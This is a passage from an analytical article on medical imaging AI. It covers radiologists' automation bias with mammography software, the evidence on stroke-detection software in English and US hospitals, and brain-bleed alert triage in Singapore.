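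| The same reader and the software, counting a cancer as found if either finds it | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| Reader alone, errors mostly shared with the software | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| The same reader and the software, counting a cancer as found if either finds it | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Reader who copies the software | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Reader who rejects 8 correct marks and searches less elsewhere | 72 | 4 | 76 |

In the second and fourth rows, the reader and the software are each as accurate as before, but together they miss 4 cancers if their errors are unrelated and 15 if they make mostly the same errors. The reader in the last row finds fewer cancers than either the software or the unaided reader. The table leaves out false alarms, which would also add up if either opinion were enough for a recall.

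The difference between 4 and 15 matters especially in EDITH's software arms, where a woman can get a normal result once one reader and the software have both cleared her. The sensitivity of each is not enough to show how many cancers this arrangement would miss. Researchers also need to report how often both miss the same cancer.

There is some evidence that the software and radiologists make different errors. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, nearly all the cancers the software missed were masses, while radiologists also missed some subtle asymmetries. But cancers that either missed tended to be smaller than average, so some of the same cancers are difficult for both. A reader who sees the software's marks before searching the image is likely to share more of its errors.

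### Does it help to read first?

One possible remedy is to have readers form their own opinion before they see the software's, as they did in London. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* as the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer, but his own experiment gives it little support.

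Six radiologists in that experiment read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the software's suggested ratings up or down by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers who saw the wrong suggestion first followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). Readers who rated the mammogram before seeing the suggestion switched from a correct rating to the wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). By a rough calculation, these results are compatible with rating first reducing errors by up to 12 percentage points or increasing them by up to 8.

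The two counts are not quite comparable, because some readers in the first group would have chosen the wrong category anyway, while everyone in the second had started with the right answer. This makes the result even less encouraging for reading first.

Other experiments show that changing one's mind after seeing the software's opinion often helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing that opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the software was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong, so the software would have to be wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases before it did more harm than good. Students' accuracy fell further when the software was wrong, by 9.6 points, and their break-even error rate would be a little under 60%. A rule against changing one's mind would therefore reduce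 overall accuracy with any reasonably accurate product.

Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* also read the images first and saw the software's output afterwards. They sometimes changed a rating because the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the software. Readers who become more confident without looking at the images again do little to check the software's findings.

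Time pressure may make wrong advice more harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in an image, once alone and once with software. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not raise this rate, but the experts relied more heavily on the advice when hurried, and their estimates suffered more.

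Reading first still has one clear advantage. If readers must record their opinion before the software's result appears, their department can later count how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it.

### Showing how sure the software is

Readers might resist wrong advice better if the software flagged its uncertain results. At the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues presented a system that classifies its results as reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain. When a result is uncertain, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

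Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that readers' average sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard software and 61.7% unaided. Specificity did not differ significantly. The gain in sensitivity is very large, but Hall does not give the number of readers or cases, and his article's summary lists the sensitivity as 93%. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers cleared showed cancer, so the test set must have contained a far higher proportion of cancers than screening does. Bahl herself calls for larger reader studies.

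The reported results also do not show how often readers followed wrong advice, so it is unclear whether the system reduced automation bias or improved accuracy in some other way. The system should help most with errors that the software marks as uncertain. If it places a cancer in the reliably negative zone, the reader has even more reason to stop looking than without the system.

An earlier paper, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, found a much smaller benefit. Accuracy improved by 2.8% when radiologists saw the software's certainty together with a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced its result. The heatmap alone did not improve accuracy.

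Heatmaps did better in Pesapane's experiment. Readers followed wrong suggestions about half as often when they had heatmaps. With heatmaps, they did so in 17.8% of readings when the suggestion came first and 17.2% when it came second. But the heatmap round always came last, when readers had already seen the mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered the suggested rating, while the heatmap probably still came from the software's original calculation, so a reader could notice that the two did not match. When software makes a mistake of its own, the heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation and may make the mistake more convincing.

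The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found mixed evidence for overlays and more consistent benefits from showing similar past cases or the evidence for and against a diagnosis. The latter two approaches are worth pursuing because they make the reader compare alternatives, but two of the studies most directly relevant to automation bias had only 10 and 16 participants.

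### Training and planted test cases

According to RSNA, Thomas Dratsch suggests teaching users how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. But accountability could make readers more likely to follow the software if they fear being sued for overruling a recorded flag. Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers a one-page summary of the software's accuracy and common mistakes, along with ten practice cases. This training may partly explain the readers' scepticism, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. Training that consists only of warnings could also lead readers to dismiss more correct marks, so practice cases should include both kinds of error.

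*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes regular tests that British mammogram readers take as part of mandatory quality checks, each using a set of 60 mammograms. These tests measure skill, but readers know they are being tested and may be more careful than usual. A screening service could add old mammograms with known outcomes to the daily list and show a wrong software result with some of them, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to test screeners.

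None of the experiments described here planted cancers that the software had missed among readers' routine mammograms. If one mammogram in 200 were such a case, someone who reads 5,000 a year would see 25 of them. That is too few to judge an individual, because the margin of error on the proportion the reader missed would be up to about 20 percentage points. For a department of 20 such readers, the margin would be about 4 points. The department would have half a per cent more reading to do and would need a reliable way to keep the planted cases out of real women's records.

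Planted cases might also counter the tendency to overlook rare targets, which Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). About 45 of every 5,000 women screened in England have cancer, so 25 planted cases would raise the number of cancers a reader sees by more than half.

Clauser recommends regularly testing the software itself on a separate set of local mammograms. A reader who has come to rely on good software may not notice when an update to the program or the X-ray machine makes the software less accurate. Testing could reduce the number of mistakes the software makes, but it would not stop readers from copying the ones that remain.

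### Loss of skill

All these remedies depend on readers who can still find a cancer without help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identified only one direct study of skill loss, which was in colonoscopy. In that study, the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths without software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had begun using it. Loss of skill is therefore plausible among people who read mammograms or stroke scans, but there is still no direct evidence of it.

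### From test sets to screening

Two-thirds of the mammograms in Taib and colleagues' experiment showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening. The software was wrong in nearly half of the cases, and in the experiments by Dratsch and Pesapane it was wrong in about 30%. A health service would not buy software with such high error rates. As in the London study, the readers' decisions did not affect any patients.

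These differences could make readers either more or less likely to follow wrong advice in daily work than in the experiments. Frequent errors in an experiment may make readers wary, so they might copy the software more in daily work, where it is usually right. Cancer is also rarer there, which would make them more likely to overlook one that the software had not marked. But they usually have earlier mammograms to compare and more reason to be careful.

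Readers in laboratory experiments also recall far more women than readers in practice. When Sossavi and colleagues adjusted their results to a realistic number of cancers, the recall rate was 20.8% with the software reading first and 16.8% with a radiologist reading first. The human readers in the London study recalled 4.2%. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even specialists, but their percentages do not apply to a screening service.

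Software could make readers miss many more of the cancers it fails to flag and still increase the total number they find. Suppose that 90 of 10,000 screened women have cancer and the software misses 18 of them. If readers found 71% of those 18 unaided but only 39% with the software, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment, they would miss about six more cancers with the software. In MASAI, radiologists with software found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than the control group. That net gain could easily include a loss of about six cancers, which the totals would not show.

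The overall gain is not guaranteed either. AuntMinnie reports on an American study of a clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Ambinder and colleagues compared 24,520 mammograms read using a later version of MASAI's software with 21,630 from earlier years and found no significant benefit.

PRAIM's data may already contain some of the missing evidence from live screening, because for many women only one of the two radiologists could see the software's results. Among women with cancer whom the software had labelled "normal", the investigators could compare how often the radiologist who could see the results cleared the images with how often the other radiologist did. They would also need to include the interval cancers, because the radiologists found so few cancers in women labelled "normal".

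## Blocked brain arteries: stroke software in English hospitals

Stroke teams have minutes to act on a scan, whereas mammogram readers can take days. Nearly three-quarters of English stroke patients first go to a primary stroke centre, which can give thrombolysis but usually cannot remove a clot (thrombectomy) (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*). Most of these centres have no specialist in brain imaging, so their doctors must decide, sometimes at night, whether to transfer a patient to a thrombectomy centre. English hospitals adopted stroke imaging software largely to help with that decision.

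### What the software computes

On a plain CT, the software detects early signs of damage, such as slight darkening of brain tissue that has lost its blood supply. It rates the extent of the damage with an ASPECTS score, which starts at 10 and drops by one point for each of ten brain regions that looks damaged. Less experienced readers may benefit most from this score, since the early changes are faint. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum* reports that the software agrees well with experts, but that its sensitivity varies between groups of patients.

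On a CT angiogram, the software follows the dye through the arteries and marks a place where a large one appears to be blocked.

A third type of scan, CT perfusion, takes repeated images of the brain as the dye passes through. The software uses how much dye arrives, and how late, to estimate which tissue is probably already dead and which is short of blood but could survive. Doctors use this mainly for patients past the first six hours. The calculation fails if the patient moves too much or the dye arrives poorly. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024) cites a study in which the software could not process 20 of 176 perfusion scans (11%), and NICE's clinical experts thought the rate might be higher in practice.

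Some newer programs use the plain CT alone to estimate whether a large artery is blocked, which is difficult for people to judge from that scan. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimate as a possible early signal for a human to act on before an angiogram.

Brainomix, a company in Oxford, sells a package that analyses all three types of scan. Its main competitors in England are RapidAI and Viz, whose software can also detect bleeding. None of these products learns from the scans it analyses in a hospital. Each company develops new versions on other scans and needs regulatory approval before releasing them.

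### From the scanner to the phone

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes how the alerts worked at four hospitals in Houston, Texas. The scanner automatically sent each angiogram to Viz's server, and the result reached the stroke team's phones in under five minutes on average. The doctors could open the images in the same app and message everyone involved. In many cases the alert arrived before the angiogram was available on the hospital's own viewing system, and long before a radiologist had interpreted it.

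The London mammogram readers looked at the images before they saw the software's marks, but a stroke doctor who gets an alert on their phone often sees the software's result first. NICE's experts advised clinicians to be cautious about changing their findings because of the software, which is hard to do for a doctor who hasn't yet read the scan when the alert arrives.

The app also lets a specialist at the thrombectomy centre see a scan from another hospital within minutes. Several of the experts and organisations NICE consulted thought this could be a key benefit, because the NHS's existing systems for sharing images were poor. Since images can be shared without the software analysing them, studies that compare hospitals with and without the whole package cannot show how much of any improvement comes from the analysis.

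### The English evaluation

Nagaratnam and colleagues used the national stroke audit, which covered 452,952 patients at 107 hospitals between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-six of the hospitals, in four regional networks, introduced Brainomix 360 Stroke for the evaluation. Six were thrombectomy centres and 20 were primary stroke centres. The researchers compared a 14-month period before any of the 26 had the software with a 14-month period from January 2022, when all of them had it. The other 81 hospitals were the comparison group.

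| | 26 evaluation hospitals | 81 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke patients, first period | 16,345 | 90,143 |
| Had thrombectomy | 376 (2.3%) | 1,431 (1.6%) |
| Stroke patients, second period | 16,179 | 92,310 |
| Had thrombectomy | 751 (4.6%) | 2,410 (2.6%) |
| Hospitals with stroke software at the end of the first period | 0 | 5 |
| Hospitals with stroke software at the end of the second period | 26 | 56 |

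The patient totals here are slightly larger than the paper's, which leave out the patients who had thrombectomy. The percentages are the published ones.

Thrombectomy doubled at the evaluation hospitals and rose by 62.5% elsewhere. The odds of having thrombectomy grew by a factor 1.24 times as large at the evaluation hospitals as at the others (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43). If the odds had grown only as fast as at the other hospitals, about 610 patients at the evaluation hospitals would have had thrombectomy in the second period. Instead, 751 did, about 140 more, with a range of roughly 50 to 220.

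By the end of the second period, 56 of the 81 other hospitals had Brainomix or a competing product, although NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) describes them as "not using the technology". The 2.6% rate therefore includes hospitals with software, and the comparison may understate the software's effect. Doctors used the software to review the scans of around 15,000 patients. NHS England states that these patients "directly benefitted", but most of them would have had the same treatment anyway.

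The second part of the evaluation compared individual patients at the 26 hospitals from January 2022 to the end of 2023. Doctors used the software for 15,377 patients with ischaemic stroke and did not use it for 13,293. Thrombectomy rates were 5.9% with the software and 3.4% without it. After adjustment for age, sex, stroke severity, earlier disability and several other factors, the odds of thrombectomy were 57% higher with the software (odds ratio 1.57, interval 1.33 to 1.86). Because thrombectomy is uncommon, this is close to a 57% higher likelihood.

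The association was stronger at primary stroke centres (odds ratio 2.34) than at thrombectomy centres (1.28), as one would expect if the software helps most where specialists are scarce. Among patients transferred from primary centres for thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to departure was 128 minutes with the software and 192 minutes without it. NHS England described this as patients "getting life-changing treatment more than an hour earlier", but the study measured when patients left the first hospital, not when treatment began. NHS England's example, 83-year-old Jean Hines, was on her way from Reading to Oxford 25 minutes after reaching the emergency department, about a fifth of the median time with the software.

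### Why the 57% is probably too high

Comparing individual patients is difficult because doctors may have chosen to use the software for those who already looked likely to need thrombectomy. Nagaratnam and colleagues had no data on why doctors did not use it for nearly half the patients. They suggest that some hospitals sent a scan to the software only if a doctor requested it. A doctor who suspects a blocked artery has more reason to do so than one whose patient has a mild stroke and is already improving.

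Patients whose scans were analysed by the software had somewhat more severe strokes and less prior disability than the other patients, and both differences make thrombectomy more likely. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but the factors they list do not include whether the patient had an angiogram or how many hours had passed since the stroke began. Without an angiogram, a patient can hardly be a candidate for thrombectomy, and the software has no images of the arteries to analyse.

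When the researchers instead weighted the patients so that the groups matched on the measured factors, the odds ratio fell from 1.57 to 1.29 (interval 1.05 to 1.58). Part of that drop occurs because the two methods estimate slightly different quantities, but the lower figure is close to the 1.24 from the comparison of hospitals.

The paper's results on thrombolysis give the best reason for doubt. In the patient comparison, patients whose scans went through the software had about twice the odds of thrombolysis (17.7% received it, against 9.0% of the others; adjusted odds ratio 1.99). But at the 26 hospitals, the thrombolysis rate fell from 15.0% to 13.2% after they got the software, much as it fell elsewhere. It should have risen if the software had caused the doubling. The doubling must therefore largely reflect which patients' scans doctors put through the software, and the same selection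 probably inflates the 57% for thrombectomy.

The comparison of hospitals avoids this problem but has others. The 26 hospitals were not a random sample, and a hospital that joins an evaluation may already be keen to improve its stroke care. Staff received training and attention along with the software. Doctors were also extending thrombectomy to more severe strokes and to patients who arrived later during these years, and some networks may have done so faster than others. The pandemic began just after the first period. Nagaratnam and colleagues argue that it affected all hospitals, but it may not have affected them equally.

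There is little evidence on whether patients recovered better with the software. At discharge, 47.1% of the software group could look after themselves, compared with 45.6% of the other group, but the software group had been less disabled to begin with. In both groups, 10.5% of patients died in hospital. Only 22.6% of patients had a six-month disability score, which was too few to use.

Four of the paper's authors, including its corresponding author, George Harston, work for Brainomix and hold share options. But a public body did the analysis, and an NHS award paid for the study. The results make it likely that introducing the package increased thrombectomy somewhat, and the gain of about 140 patients is a more believable measure of that increase than the 57%.

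### The randomised trial in Houston

Randomising individual stroke patients would be hard because an emergency team needs to know whether an alert will come. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues therefore randomised the order in which their four hospitals switched on Viz, at intervals of about six weeks. This "stepped-wedge" design compares each hospital with its own earlier results and with hospitals not yet using the software. The order was not completely random, because the university hospital was assigned the last place to give its many trainees time to prepare.

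The trial included 243 patients who had thrombectomy between January 2021 and February 2022. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before the alerts were introduced and 88 minutes afterwards. The adjusted difference was 11.2 minutes (interval 4.2 to 18.2). Allowing for gradual improvement over the months of the trial barely changed the estimate, but widened its interval to between half a minute and 22 minutes. With only four hospitals in the trial, the evidence for a time saving is good but not overwhelming.

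There was no clear difference in disability after 90 days (odds ratio for independence 1.3, interval 0.42 to 4.0). NHS England estimates that every 20 minutes of delay reduces the chance of a full recovery by around 1%, so saving 11 minutes would make a difference of about half of one per cent, which is too small for a trial of this size to detect. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but 11 minutes cannot plausibly explain that. The researchers point to fewer blockages of the carotid artery and fewer serious bleeds in the second group, and chance may also have contributed.

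All four hospitals in the Houston trial could do thrombectomies themselves, and the researchers excluded patients transferred from elsewhere. They also counted only patients who had the procedure, so the trial cannot show whether alerts lead to more thrombectomies or whether doctors overlooked anyone because no alert came. The English evaluation covers transfers and the number of thrombectomies, but was not randomised. The literature review *Current State of the Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke* found no randomised trials evaluating outcomes for individual patients.

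Other non-randomised studies report faster care. In western Sweden, the median time from CT to thrombectomy fell from 47 to 35 minutes after hospitals introduced Brainomix, according to *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*. In the American study *VALIDATE*, hospitals with Viz notified the thrombectomy specialist about 30 minutes sooner after a patient arrived than hospitals without it.

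A Spanish study suggests that the time saved may not come from the software's reading. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) compared 129 patients transferred from two hospitals near Barcelona before the introduction of a program called Methinks with 136 transferred afterwards. The hospitals did not request transfers any sooner after patients arrived (61 minutes with the program, 59 without). But the time from arrival at the first hospital to thrombectomy fell by about 31 minutes.

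The most likely reason is that the first hospitals began doing many more angiograms. The share of transferred patients who had one rose from 28% to 81%, and the thrombectomy centre then had to repeat imaging for 42% of them, down from 79%. Methinks can estimate from a plain CT whether an artery is blocked, and the researchers had hoped it would reduce the need for angiograms. The increase in angiograms seems to have helped instead. A hospital could get much of this benefit by doing the angiogram straight after the plain CT, with or without software. However, the two groups also differed, as 49% of the later patients had a blocked large artery, compared with 31% of the earlier ones.

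### NICE's conditions

NICE published its guidance in January 2024 as DG57, now called HealthTech guidance 708. It allows hospitals to use Brainomix's e-Stroke, RapidAI and Viz while researchers gather more evidence, but limits ten other products to research. NICE added Viz to the first group in May 2024, when its European safety certification reached a high enough class. Each product must also pass a national checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria. *A clinician’s quick‑start guide to implementing digital health innovations in the NHS* (Mukherjee, Shergill and Ang, 2026) describes the checklist as covering clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use.

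Hospitals may use the software only if a healthcare professional also reviews the scan. They must keep their existing protocols for reporting scans, so an alert cannot replace a radiologist's report. Specialists at other hospitals must also be able to view the shared images properly.

NICE had no evidence that the clinician's review catches the software's errors. Its reviewers found 15 accuracy studies, all of which tested the software without a clinician's review. None compared clinicians reading scans with and without the software. One study tested the software and clinicians separately, but did not report whether they missed the same clots. As with mammograms, nobody can tell without that information how many clots a clinician and the software would both miss.

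The requirement for review is therefore a reasonable precaution. The companies intend their products to support a clinician, and nobody had shown that the software was safe without one. NICE's experts also warned that the software could harm patients if it led a doctor to overlook a clot. The studies of treatment times could not rule out this harm, because they included only patients with a positive scan.

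NICE allowed the products despite such thin evidence partly because 99 of England's 107 stroke units already had stroke software and experts reported seeing benefits, so the committee thought it would be wrong to tell hospitals to stop. The other reason was cost. Brainomix charges about £30,000 a year for a thrombectomy centre and £15,000 for other stroke units, and in NICE's economic model even a small increase in thrombectomies would justify the expense. The English evaluation makes this plausible. If the software caused all of the roughly 140 additional thrombectomies, the 26 hospitals would have paid about £4,000 in licence fees for each one.

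NICE asked for evidence on four questions: how the software changes clinicians' ability to identify patients for treatment, how often it fails to analyse a scan, how it affects the time to treatment, and how many more patients get treatment. Nagaratnam and colleagues provide evidence on the fourth question and some on the third. The first question, which bears most directly on the value of human validation, is still largely open. It has also become harder to study because every stroke centre in England had the software by summer 2024, leaving none for comparison. NICE's reviewers suggested studying stored radiology reports instead.

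Two experiments have begun to provide the missing evidence. In one, reported in *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, 21 NHS clinicians detected blocked arteries more accurately and quickly with Brainomix's software than without it. But the test used only 20 cases, and the clinicians' diagnoses did not change significantly.

The other experiment also shows what the clinicians added to the software. In *Using a Deep Learning-Based Decision Support System*, four clinicians reached a joint opinion on plain CT scans from 477 patients, 112 of whom had a blocked large artery:

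| | Clinicians alone | Software alone | Clinicians with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked arteries found | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Patients without one correctly cleared | 83.0% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

The software improved the clinicians' results far more than the clinicians improved the software's. With the clinicians checking its findings, the software detected only about four more of the 112 blockages than it did alone, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives some support to the view that human review adds little. However, people are weakest at this task when reading plain CT, and the clinicians judged the images without seeing the patients.

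### Clots in the smaller arteries

Companies advertise their software's accuracy at detecting large vessel occlusions, but the figure depends on which arteries count as large. The main large arteries are the internal carotid artery, in the neck and head, and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, called M1. Beyond M1 the artery divides into thinner branches, M2 and then M3, whose layout varies from person to person.

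*Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues, 2022) tested Viz against neuroradiologists only on blockages of the carotid and M1. That is a fair test of what the product does, but a missed M2 clot would not lower the measured sensitivity. Results for one product also may not apply to another. Healio's *RapidAI may be more accurate than VizAI in detecting large vessel occlusion* (2025) reports a comparison in which RapidAI detected clots that Viz had missed.

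Yesil (2026), in *AI Stroke Tools Miss Half of Distal Occlusions*, summarises a meta-analysis that pools primary studies of CT angiography software, with 15,708 patients in all, and separates the arteries. The last column assumes that a doctor put the chance of a clot at 30% before seeing the software's result:

| Arteries | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of a clot after a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
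| Carotid and M1 | 91.6% | 92.7% | about 4% |
| M2 and M3 | 52.7% | 94.8% | about 18% |

The evidence for the smaller arteries is very weak, and the software's true sensitivity there could be well above or below 50%. Even so, a negative result means much less there than in the main arteries. Yesil advises radiologists to treat a negative result as uninformative. This is sensible when a patient's symptoms suggest a blocked branch, but it goes too far for the main arteries, where a negative result makes a clot much less likely.

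Of the 243 thrombectomy patients in Houston, 51 had a blocked M2, and 162 had a blockage of the carotid or M1. If software had the sensitivities in the table, it would miss about 24 of the M2 clots and about 14 of the others. The benefit of removing a clot is less certain in a smaller artery, so not every miss would deprive a patient of a worthwhile treatment. But a specialist should decide whether to remove the clot, and cannot do so if nobody has noticed it.

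### Who would catch a missed clot or a false alert

Suppose the software misses an M2 clot in the man of 70 who dropped his cup at breakfast. He is in a primary stroke centre, and no phone rings at the thrombectomy centre. The people who could still find the clot, or correct a false alert in another patient, are these:

| Who | Missed clot | False alert |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor with the patient | may suspect a clot from the symptoms and call the thrombectomy centre | may notice that the marked artery does not fit the symptoms |
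| Whoever looks at the angiogram first | may see the clot, less easily in a small branch | can see that the artery is open |
| The radiologist who writes the report | will probably find it, perhaps after the ambulance should have left | will correct it, perhaps after the ambulance has left |
| The specialist at the thrombectomy centre | knows nothing unless someone calls | reviews the images before operating |

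A missed clot is the more dangerous error because it prompts nobody to act. The man's speech trouble may still make his doctor look again, but milder symptoms are less likely to do so. Half the patients in the English study scored no more than 4 or 5 on the stroke scale, which runs to 42. NICE's experts thought that doctors would eventually find most missed clots because the symptoms would persist, but by then the patient might no longer be eligible for thrombectomy.

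The radiologist's report is the most reliable safeguard in the table, so it matters that hospitals keep their existing reporting protocols. But the report is also often the slowest safeguard. A hospital could reduce the risk by requiring staff to call the thrombectomy centre about every patient with severe symptoms, whatever the software's result.

Several people are likely to catch a false alert, and NICE's experts agreed that one of them would do so before it led to an unnecessary thrombectomy. False alerts mostly waste time, but they sometimes send a patient on a needless ambulance journey far from family. They will be common. If 100 of 1,000 patients who have an angiogram have a blocked main artery, software with the accuracy in the table above would correctly flag 92 of them and falsely flag 66 other patients. More than four in ten alerts would be wrong, and specialists who get many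 false alerts at night may start to respond more slowly.

In Spain, neurologists transferred about 70 patients even though the Methinks software had estimated a low probability of a blocked artery from the plain CT. Of the 62 transferred patients with a high probability, about 41 had thrombectomy. In total, 65 patients had the procedure, so about 24 of them must have had a low result or none. If the neurologists had relied on the plain CT result alone, more than a third of the patients who had thrombectomy might not have been transferred. Most of them also had an angiogram, so the neurologists did not have to rely only on their own judgement.

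### What the clinician knows that the scan does not

Doctors use a patient's symptoms to work out which arteries to check. The left side of the brain controls the right side of the body and, in most people, speech. If a man has lost his speech and the use of his right arm, the doctor should search the arteries on the left. If the software flags a blocked artery on the right, that blockage probably did not cause his stroke. It may be an old one that his brain has adapted to. The severity of the stroke also strongly influences the decision to treat. In the English study, each additional point on the stroke scale was associated with 18% higher odds of thrombectomy.

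Doctors usually learn the time of onset from the patient, a relative or the ambulance crew. When someone wakes up with symptoms, nobody knows when the stroke began. A perfusion scan can then help doctors decide on treatment, but it does not show the time of onset.

The medicines a patient already takes matter most for thrombolysis. A patient who took a blood thinner that morning may be at too great a risk of bleeding for a clot-dissolving drug, yet still be a good candidate for thrombectomy. That patient's scan could look identical to the scan of someone who had not taken a blood thinner. The English researchers did not adjust for medicines, so they cannot show how often medicines changed a treatment decision.

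Doctors also need to know how independently the patient was living before the stroke. In the English study, each additional point on the scale of disability before the stroke was associated with about 46% lower odds of thrombectomy. Someone who already needed constant care has less independence to regain, though they may still have much to lose. The software can mark the same clot in that patient and in someone who was working the day before, but the decision to remove it depends on what recovery is possible and whether the patient would want the procedure.

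## Brain bleeds and aneurysms: alerts in Singapore and a silent test in New York

Fresh bleeding is usually easier to see on a plain CT than a blocked artery, so a large part of the delay can be the wait for someone to open the scan. Software that detects a possible intracranial haemorrhage (ICH) can shorten that wait by alerting a radiologist. Singapore General Hospital began using these alerts routinely in January 2026, according to *中央医院借助AI工具 六分钟识别脑出血患者*, a Chinese-language report in the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

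### From alert to report in Singapore

The hospital does about 50 head CTs a day, and about 10% of them show bleeding. Its radiologists used to read the scans mostly in queue order. Now a program called iScreen, which the hospital developed with the local company Iota MedTech, analyses each scan in about six minutes. According to Yap (2026) in *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans*, iScreen marks any scan with signs of a bleed "ICH positive" and texts both the attending doctor and a neuroradiologist, a radiologist who specialises in the brain. The neuroradiologist reviews that scan ahead of the others and reports a confirmed bleed to the attending doctor.

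Yap compares the six minutes with the 30 minutes to an hour that the hospital's radiologists need for urgent cases, but at six minutes the doctors have only an unchecked alert, not a radiologist's report. With iScreen, the checked report is ready within 30 minutes, compared with up to about an hour before, according to Lianhe Zaobao. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* similarly compares mean times in 375 emergency patients, which were 11.9 minutes for the software and 70.9 minutes for radiologists. That difference does not show how much sooner a patient would get a checked result.

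The attending doctor gets the text at the same time as the neuroradiologist, so the attending doctor may have an unchecked finding for 20 minutes or more. Calling a neurosurgeon in that time does little harm if the alert is false, but reversing a blood thinner should wait until a qualified person has looked at the scan.

### The 6.9% are missed bleeds

The hospital measured iScreen's sensitivity at 93.1% on 3,475 scans from November and December 2025, just before routine use began. This means the software missed 6.9% of bleeds. Yap mistakenly describes the 6.9% as false positives among the flagged cases, but sensitivity describes only patients who have a bleed. If 10% of the scans showed bleeding, the software missed about 24 bleeds in two months, or one every two to three days.

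The mistake hides missed bleeds, which are the more dangerous kind of error. When the AI misses a bleed, as when it misses a clot, it sends no alert and the scan stays in the queue.

Sensitivity doesn't measure how many alerts are false. With one scan in ten showing a bleed, about half of iScreen's alerts would be false at 90% specificity, but only about 9% at 99%. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the software's accuracy, sensitivity and other measures all exceed 90%, so its specificity could be near either figure.

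The software shows no reading for scans without a positive result. This is probably safer than the "normal" label in PRAIM, which may have made some radiologists less watchful. But a missing reading could mean that the software found no bleeding or that it failed to analyse the scan. Staff need a way to tell these apart, and the attending doctor should not assume that a scan shows no bleeding because no text message arrived.

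The share of bleeds that took more than an hour to report fell from 14.6% to 5% with iScreen. At about five bleeds a day, late reports would fall from about five a week to fewer than two. The figures come from a before-and-after comparison, so staffing or extra attention to bleeds during the launch may explain part of the improvement. It would help to know how many of the remaining late reports were for bleeds that iScreen had missed.

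### What an alert does to the queue

Suppose eight scans are waiting, each takes six minutes to read with or without an alert, and the last one shows a bleed. In queue order, the radiologist opens that scan after 42 minutes. If an alert moves it to the front, the radiologist opens it at once, but the other seven patients each wait six minutes longer. Those delays add up to 42 minutes, so the total waiting time is the same.

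This is worthwhile when the bleed is urgent and the other scans are not. But if the software misses a bleed in one of the other seven patients, that patient waits longer than they would have without the software. So does a patient with a different emergency, because iScreen detects only bleeding. For example, a doctor may be waiting for a radiologist to rule out a bleed before giving thrombolysis to someone with a blocked artery.

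In Singapore, the added delay for unflagged scans should usually be small. If iScreen's specificity is 95%, it would produce about seven alerts a day among 50 head scans, so few patients would have more than one or two others move ahead of them. Delays would be longer in a department with a long queue and many false alarms. A hospital can limit the risk by setting a maximum wait for unflagged scans and letting doctors override the software's order when they are worried about a patient.

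Alerts can save little time where radiologists already open every scan within minutes. They should save the most time for patients nobody had considered urgent. *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU* describes an early example, in which software from Arbabshirani and colleagues moved the scans of 60 patients from "routine" to immediate reading. The median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19. The software also identified five bleeds that had gone undiagnosed, a benefit that does not depend on the order in which scans are read.

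### Faster reports in some hospitals but not in others

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), a University of Alabama at Birmingham study led by Cody Savage, found that alerts from the Israeli company Aidoc brought no benefit. The study covered nearly 10,000 head CTs from 2021, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. The alerts did not improve radiologists' detection of bleeds, and the average reporting time for scans with a bleed was slightly longer with them. Radiology Business reported that the radiologists' accuracy decreased, but Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* reports no difference.

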